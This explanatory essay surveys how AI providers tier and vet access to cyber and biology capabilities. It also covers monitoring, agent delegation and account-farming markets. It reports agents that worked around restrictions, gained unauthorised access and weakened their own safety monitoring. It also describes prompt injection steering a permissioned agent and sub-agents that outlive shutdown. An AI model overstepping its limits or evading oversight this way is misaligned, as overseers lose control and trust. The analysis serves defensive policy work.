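On June 2 Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to around 200. It chose organisations whose code an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners were based in more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's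 *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Inviting 150 every two months would take more than two centuries to reach 200,000, so invitation could only be a first step.

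Anthropic was already running a second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which took applications. It had promised the programme in April for professionals whose work its new safeguards would interrupt. The programme had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. For several months, a security team could apply for relaxed safeguards on these weaker models but needed an invitation to use Mythos.

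By June the two companies' approaches were converging. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described both as turning to selective access, which made them a new centre of power because they helped decide which defenders could use the best tools. That month Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Glasswing members first and said it would soon extend access through a broader programme. The government's export order then interrupted everyone's access.

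In August Anthropic tried to reach more defenders by giving them Mythos's results without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can steer it. Enterprise customers could now run Claude Security, a code scanner, with Mythos 5 as its model. The scanner returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but customers cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

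This approach needs much less vetting, because a customer who can receive only patches and alerts has fewer ways to do harm. It still carries risk, because a description of a serious flaw also helps someone who wants to exploit it, and a scanner can't always determine who owns the code it scans. The customer is also limited to tasks the product's designers thought of, so a tester who needs to try something unusual still needs access to the model itself.

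On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program. It divided the program into three tiers, all with Mythos models, and moved Glasswing's members into the top one. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only selected US organisations could use it, but from October individual researchers could apply. The price also fell, which may matter as much to freelancers as the change in the rules. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, compared with $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2.

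OpenAI argued for broad access and Anthropic started with about 50 partners, but that difference has mostly gone. Both companies now take applications from people they don't know, reserve offensive work for organisations and have a top level that few customers can reach. Anthropic now even relaxes the restrictions on its strongest security model for individuals, which OpenAI doesn't do for GPT‑6.2 Astra.

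That reversal is smaller than it sounds, because an approved user gains more from relaxed safeguards than from moving between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Defense Access still excludes exploit development, however capable Mythos is. The models are also closer in ability than their separate access rules might suggest. On the CVE Rediscovery security test, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, while the less restricted Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off.

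The government's role is a more lasting difference. Anthropic gives US officials a formal part in reviewing applications to its top tier, while OpenAI describes Daybreak reviews as its own. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with private- and public-sector members might eventually be best suited to run large projects like Glasswing.

### Identity checks and spending limits for developers

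In 2025, before it had any cyber tiers, OpenAI introduced organisation verification for companies that wanted to use its upcoming models through its API, which lets a customer's own software call a model. Under the original rules, according to heise online's *AI access only with verification*, a company representative had to present a government ID, and each person could complete only one verification every 90 days. Unverified companies could still use models that OpenAI had already released. OpenAI said that a small number of developers had broken its terms and that it wanted to curb unsafe use.

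This check established who was behind an account but not what they wanted to do with it. It also unlocked new models and features in general, rather than help with one dangerous kind of work. It was useful mainly because it slowed down anyone trying to collect verified accounts. Under the 90-day rule, one person could verify about four organisations a year, so verifying 100 in a year would have required the documents of roughly 25 people. That would hinder a small-time fraudster, but an organised group could get the documents at modest expense.

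OpenAI's usage tiers, which rise with a customer's spending, provide even weaker evidence of trustworthiness than Amazon's email quotas, which also take recipients' complaints into account. Such limits are still useful beneath a stricter scheme because they restrict how much a new account can do before anyone has reviewed it.

Anthropic briefly made one feature depend on when a customer had joined. The feature lets users edit the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning. People who want to copy a model's abilities can use it to extract reasoning that Anthropic means to protect. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that new API accounts could no longer make these edits, while existing accounts still could. Anthropic exempted existing accounts to avoid breaking software that relied on the feature, not to reward long-standing customers. It plans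 to apply the restriction to everyone with future models.

### Tiers for biology

Anthropic and OpenAI have built similar schemes for biology. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it let ordinary users ask about elementary biology and medicine, and it had cut false alarms on such questions by 85% since Fable 5's launch. But it sent their questions about life-science research and development to its less capable Opus models, which might still answer them.

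The abilities Anthropic restricted are valuable to honest researchers. Anthropic had asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Two outside organisations tested the designs across 12 targets, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. Anthropic judged that the model still fell short of the next risk level in its safety policy for biological and chemical weapons, but it kept the restrictions on research biology.

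Scientists can get past those restrictions through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Participants use Mythos with safeguards that allow professional research and development, but Anthropic's protections in other fields still apply. The first participants had joined by September, and by late November life-science researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

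OpenAI has two routes for biology users, one that loosens the restrictions on its general models and one that provides a specialised model. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the general models and is open only to organisations. An applicant has to prove its identity and show that its research fits its mission. A drug company that wants help with a vaccine should find this easy. The approved uses also include public-health work and supervised teaching.

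The contract puts much of the responsibility on the institution. A customer must notify OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. Its security commitments include channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for threats from its own staff. If use that breaches the terms harms a third party, the customer must cover OpenAI's liability, a clause that may slow a university's legal review. Government bodies are exempt from this clause if the law forbids them to agree to it.

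The specialised model is GPT‑Rosalind, which helps with tasks such as analysing genetic data and planning experiments. OpenAI first offered it to qualified business customers in the United States in April, then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI judges applicants on whether their research has a clear public benefit, whether they have proper oversight, and whether they can restrict the model to approved staff on secure systems. In May it also started a programme for defence against pandemics. The programme sponsors vetted outside developers who want to build biosecurity tools with GPT‑Rosalind, according to *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026).

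GPT‑Rosalind now has two tiers. Discovery is for everyday science, such as reviewing papers, interpreting lab protocols and writing code, and uses an older version of the model with its own safeguards. Research is for frontier scientific work and includes GPT‑5.5 Rosalind Research. A limited set of Research organisations can also use GPT‑6 Rosalind Research. Organisations with Discovery access must pass a further review to move up to Research, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

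OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, although Research users get the more powerful models. This makes sense if vetting and monitoring can partly replace each other, as they do in the admission rule, because OpenAI knows less about Discovery customers. But monitoring also catches what vetting can't, such as a thief using a stolen account. Since a thief could do more damage with a Research account, there is a good argument for monitoring both tiers equally closely.

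University labs in the United States can apply through a separate academic plan, which doesn't include API access. The head of the lab applies, and the approval covers only that lab. A lab whose university has an Enterprise agreement with OpenAI applies through that agreement instead.

None of OpenAI's biology routes is open to individuals working alone, as freelance bug hunters do in security. Freelancers have long been a normal part of security research, and many companies pay them. Most biological research takes place in institutions with safety committees, controlled stores and someone who answers for what happens in the lab, so a provider can rely on existing oversight. The possible harm is also larger and harder to reverse than that of a computer break-in. A retired virologist or a scientist between jobs may have excellent reasons to ask for access, but they first have to find an institution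 willing to apply for them.

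## Enforcing tiers when an agent does the work

Providers approve companies rather than individual requests, and one company may send thousands of requests a day from coding assistants, customer-service bots and agents that run overnight. Only a few of those requests should face looser restrictions, so OpenAI and Anthropic both require larger customers to specify where their approval applies.

### One request from an approved company

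Suppose a bank has been approved for Daybreak Red, and one of its testers wants an agent to check whether attackers could still break into a newly patched server. Even after approval, OpenAI leaves every Daybreak control off until an owner of the bank's API account turns on a tier for a named project, which is a part of the account with its own API keys. The person who runs the project can't do this alone, and the account's default project can't have a tier.

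The agent's request then needs three compatible parts: a key from that project, the name of a model the bank may use, and a setting that selects Blue, Red or standard safeguards. Selecting Red doesn't switch the request to a more permissive model. If the agent calls GPT‑6.1 Terra without the setting, it gets standard safeguards. Staff who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, have a toggle instead, which is off by default.

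Next, the request goes through the safeguards. OpenAI distinguishes between blocks by the surrounding system and refusals by the model itself. The system can stop a request, slow it down or send it to a fallback model. Approved customers can still encounter both blocks and refusals. By default, OpenAI also keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may include the prompt and the response.

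OpenAI suggests checking the setup by asking for a working exploit for a known React flaw and running it only on a local machine. In OpenAI's example of a successful check, the exploit works on a vulnerable copy and fails on a patched one. If the request is refused, the cause could be an old key, the wrong model, a missing setting or a request that OpenAI won't allow even with Red, and the tester can't tell which from the refusal.

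Anthropic's controls work in a similar way. On Claude Console, an administrator assigns a tier to a non-default workspace and adds only the people who need it. On the Enterprise plan, the administrator assigns the tier to a custom role. Anthropic also keeps a Console workspace inactive until it meets certain security requirements. For the two higher tiers, API keys must be turned off, so Anthropic doesn't rely only on the customer's word for that control. Smaller customers get less protection against mistakes, because access turns on automatically on individual and Team plans, and on a Team plan it covers every user.

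Starting with permission switched off prevents customers from accidentally getting access meant for testers. The bank's red team and its customer chatbot may share an account, and if approval covered the whole account, anyone using the chatbot would reach a model with reduced refusals. This default follows the security principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the permissions its task requires. Separate projects should also make monitoring easier, since an exploit request that is normal from a testing project would be alarming from one that answers questions about mortgages.

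However, the per-request setting mainly prevents accidental use of Red. Anyone with the project's key can still select it, including an agent that writes its own requests. A company that wants to stop an agent from using Red has to give the agent a key from a project where Red is off.

### Three ways to build the gate

In 2025, Wybitul proposed a more precise form of access control than today's tiers. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge in each field into categories, each with its own check. In a biology example, anyone could get basic knowledge, an ID check would unlock protocols for CRISPR (a gene-editing method), and a biosafety certificate would unlock details of viral surface proteins. The system would identify the category of each answer the model produced and check whether the user had the right credential.

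The system would refuse the request in clear cases and tell the user which check would unlock the answer. In doubtful cases, it could let the model finish, record more than usual and review the answer before the user saw it. It could also tighten restrictions on people who repeatedly broke the rules.

With a scheme like this, a vaccine researcher could get one kind of restricted biology help without getting access to the rest. But drawing the categories would be hard. Wybitul suggests dividing work with a dangerous pathogen into components, such as purification and the use of special equipment, and rating each by how often it serves harmless purposes, but concedes that some harmful projects may consist entirely of components that honest scientists need.

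The system also needs a way to recognise or withhold restricted material. The simplest way is to run one model for everyone and change the safeguards around it. OpenAI does this with Daybreak Blue, an API alias for a general-purpose model with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. This lets the provider adjust a classifier quickly and apply different rules to each request.

This approach has a weakness because the ability remains in the model. Providers often use a smaller, faster model as the classifier, and Wybitul warns that attackers can exploit the difference in capability by phrasing a request so that the main model can interpret it but the classifier can't. Classifiers also block some legitimate requests. One existing system that Wybitul cites wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries.

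A provider can instead train a separate permissive model to do specialist work well and let only approved accounts call it. SiliconANGLE describes GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, the model behind Daybreak Red, as a custom version of GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls its cyber models "purpose-trained", according to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*.

Wybitul describes a stronger separation, in which the ordinary model never learns the restricted material. OpenAI's public models still have the hacking skill, though safeguards restrict its use. Removing it would mean training a different model for each set of permissions, possibly dozens, which Wybitul considers impractical.

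### A model with removable knowledge

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) tested a cheaper way to get the same effect. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), trains one model whose specialist knowledge sits in parts that the provider can switch off. Most of the researchers work at the company AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic, which also provided computing power for the larger experiments.

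A language model consists of many layers, each containing a block of calculations called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds a small module beside it for each restricted field. With four fields, the output for an input x is

core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + m₃ · module₃(x) + m₄ · module₄(x)

Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The provider sets these values, so it could turn on the virology module only for approved laboratories.

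The training process puts virology knowledge in the virology module. When the model reads virology text, the core and the module together predict the next word. The module always learns from the result, but in the main experiment the core learned from it only half the time. On general text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes active so that the core learns to work with modules on or off.

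For the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language. The Lisp code stood in for a company's private code.

Data filtering means training a separate model for each set of permissions and leaving out the text that model shouldn't learn from. It is the strictest method because the model is never trained on the restricted text, but covering five sets of permissions took five training runs. GRAM needed only one, and its results were close to filtering's on general text, the fields it was meant to keep and the fields it was meant to remove.

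The researchers also tried to recover a removed field, as an attacker might, by retraining the model on about half a million tokens of text from that field. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about chosen topics, lost most of its effect.

The scores are compute ratios. A ratio of 1 means that a model predicts a type of text as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, while 0.6 means that it does only as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The researchers gave detailed scores for a smaller test on two million synthetic children's stories, in which they treated four story topics as restricted:

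| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Small add-ons trained afterwards (LoRA) | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Given the start of a story about a strange whirring noise, the GRAM model wrote about a small alien when its alien module was on and about tiny robots when it was off. The removed topics still score 0.77, partly because all the stories share the same simple language. Letting specialist text update the core also involves a trade-off. Always doing so, rather than never, raised the score on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but it also raised the score on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89.

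LoRA, which trains a small add-on for each field after the main training, did about as well as GRAM in the 800-million-parameter test. But LoRA's scores generally fell when several add-ons ran together, while GRAM's virology score held steady with all four modules on, so one GRAM model could serve any of 16 combinations of fields. GRAM was also less affected by missing labels, which matters because nobody can label the whole internet accurately. When the researchers labelled only half the training text, removed fields scored 0.60 with GRAM, compared with 0.85 for filtering and 0.85 for LoRA (lower is better).

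Removal worked better in larger models. Across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between kept and removed fields widened as size increased, though the researchers ran the two largest sizes only once each. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model also did suspiciously well on virology, the field it was meant to keep. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they combined updates during training, which they made for GRAM only at that size. At 200 million parameters, the same change raised performance on the kept fields from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely affected the removed ones, which supports their explanation.

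Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether the results hold for frontier models, or whether the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant would blur the separation. They can't fully explain GRAM's advantages over LoRA, and building GRAM into a commercial model would take a lot of work. They measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models can carry out dangerous tasks. An attacker with much more text or computing power could probably recover some of what GRAM removed, as with filtering.

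Their most serious caveat, at least for cybersecurity, is that some abilities may be impossible to separate. The cybersecurity text in the experiment came from academic papers on security, networking, operating systems and cryptography. Removing that module would reduce the model's knowledge of the research, but the model could still learn from ordinary code how to find flaws, and a provider can't remove that code without ruining the model's ability to program. GRAM therefore looks more promising for virology, where more of the dangerous knowledge is specialised.

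Wybitul had sketched a related design but had not tested it. The model would activate the part of itself that held virology knowledge whenever a question required it, and that activation would trigger a check of the user's permissions. An attacker who prevented the part from activating would also lose access to that knowledge.

### Permission that passes to someone else

All three designs set what help an account can get, but an agent can pass that help on to sub-agents. Suppose the bank's tester asks an agent to check the payment servers, and the agent starts three sub-agents: one to read security advisories on the web, one to scan the servers and one to write exploits. If they all use the same key and setting, the sub-agent that reads web pages can also get help with exploits. Someone who plants instructions on one of those pages could then try to direct an agent with Red permissions without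 applying for them.

Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy. As *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts it, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." This can also happen between two agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks another agent that has it to act on its behalf. Language models are especially prone to comply because developers generally don't train them to question the prompt sender's authority.

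The usual remedy is to pass on less permission at each step. In the scheme from *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an agent that delegates part of a task may grant access only to the resources that part requires. *Delegation Without Trust* adds that every step should trace back to a grant by a human. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), some systems enforce such limits with cryptography, so a sub-agent can't widen its own permission. The bank could do something simpler today by giving the web-reading sub-agent a key from a project without Daybreak.

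Turning the tester's instruction into limits that software can enforce is harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "authorization envelope" that states the permitted operations, targets, recipients and time window, and how far the agent may delegate. For the tester, that might mean scanning four named servers until Friday, with one level of sub-agents and no data leaving the bank. Daybreak's tier setting determines what kind of help the agent can get, but it sets none of these limits, including which servers the agent may attack.

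Withdrawing permission is also complicated once an agent has delegated work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of "orphaned instances", sub-agents that keep running after someone shuts down the agent in charge of them. It recommends that withdrawing permission interrupt agents that are already running, because a check at the start of a long task can't reflect later changes. A provider that suspends an account can refuse the account's next request, but it may not be able to stop a program the agent has already started on the customer's machine.

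A company's own customers can also gain its access, as they would if the bank put a Red-enabled model behind its public chatbot. Both providers' internal-use rules forbid this, and their account controls help companies comply. OpenAI tells companies that also serve customers to enable Daybreak only in internal projects. Cyber Daily reports that members of OpenAI's partner programme can get Blue or Red depending on the work.

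On Anthropic's Console, a company can keep customer traffic in one workspace and its cyber permissions in another. A Team plan can't be divided this way, so Anthropic tells companies on that plan not to serve customers from an account with cyber access unless Anthropic has approved the service.

These rules should prevent most accidental sharing, because an honest company now has to choose where its permission applies and keep customers out of that place. They do less against a company that breaks them on purpose, since a customer's question can look the same as an employee's once it passes through the company's software. Even an approved product that hides the model from customers may have to read their files, which could contain planted instructions.

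### Monitoring without reading the customer's data

Providers look for patterns that can't be seen in a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Each looks like an isolated attempt, but together they are obviously suspicious. Spying and extortion campaigns can also spread across many sessions and accounts.

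On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, even for business customers whose content it previously didn't store at all (zero data retention). Its staff can't read the data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

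Many companies objected, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that companies would have to notify all their customers and update contracts before another firm could hold their data. Some must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. A promise that Anthropic's reviewers would rarely look at the data wasn't enough for them.

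OpenAI took advantage of the complaint in August, when it published *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer's content stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI now generally requires this system for API projects that combine GPT‑6 Cyber with zero data retention.

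In response to its customers, Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 of them and is introducing it in phases from autumn 2026. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of activity and send any alerts directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. In the meantime, Anthropic is letting eligible companies use its Fable models with zero retention.

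Both systems answer the confidentiality objection well, but they give the provider less to act on. If a thief is using a bank's stolen key, sending the alert to the bank makes sense, because the bank is the victim and can cancel the key. If the customer is a front company that criminals set up to get access, the alert goes to the criminals. OpenAI's limited signal helps here because the company can use it to decide whether to step in. But OpenAI can't read the conversation to check for a false alarm unless the customer chooses to share it.

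In serious cases, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention on particular models from a specific customer and let staff review content that its classifiers flag. It has to notify the customer in writing first, which would warn a malicious one. Anthropic requires data retention in its Cyber Verification Program by default, but organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally without it. An exempt organisation can therefore have broad permissions while Anthropic keeps no record of what it does with them. That is reasonable only if Anthropic vets those organisations more carefully than the rest.

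### Agents that exceed their authority

Even perfect vetting and monitoring of users wouldn't guarantee that agents do only what those users ask. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In October it disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic itself was the user in these cases, so stricter identity checks would not have prevented them.

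OpenAI made a similar disclosure that month. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Reduced refusals could make such behaviour more dangerous, because an agent that oversteps would be blocked less often.

Companies can limit the damage by checking an agent's actions outside the model, where the agent can't override the result. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that tracks the permission passed from one agent to the next and compares each request with what the agents have already done. It can block a combination of actions that would be harmless separately, such as reading a confidential file and then sending a message outside the company. The checks took less than a millisecond in nearly all cases, but they also interfered with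 legitimate work. In one set of tests, the agents' usefulness fell by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in another.

That is a heavy burden for an agent that sorts email, but probably a reasonable one for an agent that writes exploits. The bank can also use less burdensome controls. OpenAI advises new Daybreak customers to start with a narrow task, name the person who will review it and involve people in decisions about serious findings. The bank's network could block the testing agent from reaching anything except the four servers on the tester's list. That limit would hold whether a web page had tricked the agent, the agent had misread its instructions or it had kept going after the job was done.

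## Account farming, resale and stolen access

Project settings, logs and sub-agent limits all assume that the person using an account is the one the provider approved. A market has grown up that breaks this assumption for money. It offers several routes to a model, which threaten different tiers:

| Route | What the provider sees | Tiers most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-created accounts | Many new customers with working phone numbers | Ordinary access |
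| Rented identities | A real person who passed the ID check | Anything an ID check alone unlocks, and possibly the lowest cyber tiers |
| Stolen sessions and keys | A known customer who has already logged in | Whatever tier the victim has |
| Relays | The relay's account instead of the real user's | Whatever tier the relay's accounts have, usually ordinary access |
| Approved insiders who share access | An approved user at work | The highest tiers |

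A relay has to obtain the access it sells, usually by one of the other routes. Nearly all measurements of this market cover ordinary accounts. Evidence about vetted tiers is much scarcer, and the best of it comes from a single incident.

### How one person can pose as thousands

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Microsoft researcher John Douceur explained why mass-created accounts are so hard to prevent. The paper is named after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. Douceur considered a network where computers have no information about each other except the messages they exchange. One computer has to determine whether ten names belong to ten machines or to one machine using all ten.

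When nobody can vouch for the identities, the computer can only test them. It could send each identity a puzzle that takes an ordinary machine a minute to solve, and require every answer within that minute. An ordinary machine could then answer for only one identity, but a machine ten times as powerful could answer for ten. If the puzzles went out at different times, even an ordinary machine could solve them one after another and obtain any number of identities. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem, because a cheat who already has enough accepted identities can use them to vouch for more.

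Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority to certify identities, one party can pose as many unless all the machines have similar resources and are tested at the same time. Those conditions are unrealistic in a large network. Douceur's attacker uses many names at once, unlike Friedman and Resnick's cheats, who used one after another.

Controlling its own sign-up page doesn't let an AI provider tell which of its customers are the same person. A code sent by text message tests resources, much like the puzzle. It shows that the applicant controls a phone number, so someone who buys 1,000 numbers can pass 1,000 times. Government ID is better because the state has already tried to give each person one identity, and so comes close to being Douceur's trusted authority. But his result is about telling people apart, and passports can prove that 1,000 applicants are different people even if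 all of them have rented their names to the same buyer.

### The relay trade

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but many developers there use it through relays, which they call "transfer stations". Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described this trade in 2026. Customers pay a relay in Chinese currency and send it their requests, which the relay forwards to Anthropic from accounts it controls. Relays can charge as little as 10% of Anthropic's own prices.

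Few people run every part of the trade. Some merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, while others supply phone numbers and payment cards. Recruiters get past identity checks by enlisting real people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America. The relay operator spreads customers' requests over a pool of accounts and replaces the ones the provider bans. Customers include students, professors, software companies and resellers who divide the access further. If a provider shuts down one relay, the relay's suppliers and customers remain, and Qian writes that a new relay can open within hours. Her description draws partly on informal conversations, so it is better evidence of how the trade works than of how large each part is.

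Relays can undercut the official price because they often don't pay it. They collect free credits meant for new customers, or split a $200 monthly subscription among several people. Some use stolen cards. Customers' conversations may be worth more than the fees, because AI developers can use them as training data. Qian heard this from Chinese developers but couldn't verify it. In September, Anthropic (2026) supported the claim by reporting that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought transcripts from data vendors, recorded by intermediaries that passed users' requests to Claude. It also said that another Chinese company, MiniMax, had set up its own relay through a shell company, apparently to collect such transcripts.

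Both companies wanted the transcripts for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The three campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also produce, so many of the accounts may have looked normal on their own.

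Later campaigns obtained more exchanges from fewer accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to a news report carried by radio station WDEZ. At the peak, over 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million a day, or more than 800 each. The number of accounts a provider finds is therefore a poor measure of how much access those accounts supplied. All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on China.

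Having plenty of accounts did not give these companies everything they wanted. According to Anthropic, Z.ai, the maker of GLM‑5.3, tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable but eventually gave up because the model's cyber safeguards were spoiling the results. Its staff then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This suggests that restricting a capability can work even against people who can easily get accounts, but also that they will go to whichever provider restricts it least.

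A relay also hides who is making a request. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot quietly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The customer thought the request was going to Moonshot's model, and Anthropic had no customer record for whoever sent it.

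Smaller relays advertise in English. In 2026, Okta, a company that sells login software, found one that charged 5% to 15% of the official price for Claude. The relay claimed to pool Amazon cloud accounts, each with $100 of free credit. An error in its setup revealed that it had 872 active users. Because the accounts were with Amazon, Anthropic's checks on its own customers would not have covered the people who opened them.

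Okta also studied an AI video company that offered free trials and had received more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses. According to Okta's technical post, the attempts ran from June 2023 to July 2026, but Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, puts them all in one month of 2026. Because these dates conflict, the figure shows that the practice exists but not how fast it happens.

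### What buyers get

Sellers cheat their customers too. Okta reports that one charged $40 for an account that he falsely said would turn into a paid membership after the trial. *Код вне доступа* (Белый, 2026), an article in the newspaper Izvestia, reports that people in Russia, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, were overpaying for accounts that might not work.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT‑6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They sent the same questions to the relays and the official services and compared how often the answers were correct. Accuracy differed at 7 of the 10 relays that charged less than the official price and at 2 of the 10 that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, the gap between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the researchers did not choose the relays at random.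 When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, six relays differed from the official service again. A relay might have swapped in a cheaper model, but hidden instructions or different settings could also explain the results.

Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues could check the bill at only one of the five, which charged for the extra tokens. A relay that advertises low prices may therefore still be expensive to use.

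Another relay disabled three of the researchers' keys after the model refused requests on safety grounds. The researchers don't know why, but a relay has a reason to drop customers who might get its accounts banned. If many relays do this, they may be less useful to attackers than their prices suggest. The study used harmless requests, so it can't show whether this is true. It also doesn't show where the relays get their accounts or whether any of them sell access with fewer refusals.

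### Stolen sessions and keys

After someone logs in to a website, their browser stores a session token so they don't have to enter the password again. A thief who copies a working token can often take over the session without the password or the second login factor. Infostealer malware, which people often install by accident with pirated or fake software, collects these tokens along with API keys and passwords.

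In August 2026, Okta analysed data that criminals had taken from 5,871 infected machines and released free on the messaging service Telegram. The data contained 561 Anthropic session tokens, 164 of which had not expired, and 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two other AI services. Sellers release such batches to advertise their paid collections, so this one is weak evidence of the total number of stolen accounts. An unexpired token can still fail, for instance if a company accepts logins only from its own internet addresses. According to Sophos, a security company, sellers on criminal forums also advertise API keys through shared accounts and brokers.

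Resellers who use stolen keys heavily tend to get caught because the victim receives a huge bill. One organisation's bill came to nearly $1 million. But an attacker who wants one exploit might add only a few dollars to a company's bill, which nobody would notice.

Theft threatens vetted tiers most directly, because the thief gets the victim's permissions without applying for them. Okta's data doesn't show whether any of the stolen tokens belonged to approved users. A thief would still face the blocks that apply to approved accounts. OpenAI says that for GPT‑5.5 these covered stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting third parties' systems.

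### The cost of replacing banned accounts

The phone check is usually the cheapest part of a fake account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index that tracks what sellers charge for text-message verifications. Its researchers found 17 sellers and kept the ten with the most web traffic. They use four at a time to calculate prices and hold the rest in reserve. The index covers more than 500 platforms in every country and records how many verifications each seller has in stock.

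Between July 2024 and July 2025, phone verification for a fake account cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute Japan's high price to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. This suggests that identity rules for phone numbers make fake accounts more expensive, although the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from the cost of the cards. Where a platform accepts foreign numbers, buyers can use numbers from a cheaper country.

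Replacing the 20,000 accounts in Anthropic's example would cost $5,200 at the US price. If each account also needed a real person to pass an identity check, paying those people $30 each would cost $600,000. The $30 is an assumption based on Qian's report that iris scans for Worldcoin, a digital identity project, sold for less than that. Neither price was measured for verified AI accounts. The Cambridge page lists no AI services, and a person who has to show a passport and may have to repeat the check later could demand much more than someone who sits for one scan.

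Some purchases also fail. The Cambridge researchers' attempts to verify US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. At a 21% success rate, a buyer who had to pay for failures would spend about $1.24 per successful verification instead of $0.26, or about $24,800 for 20,000 of them.
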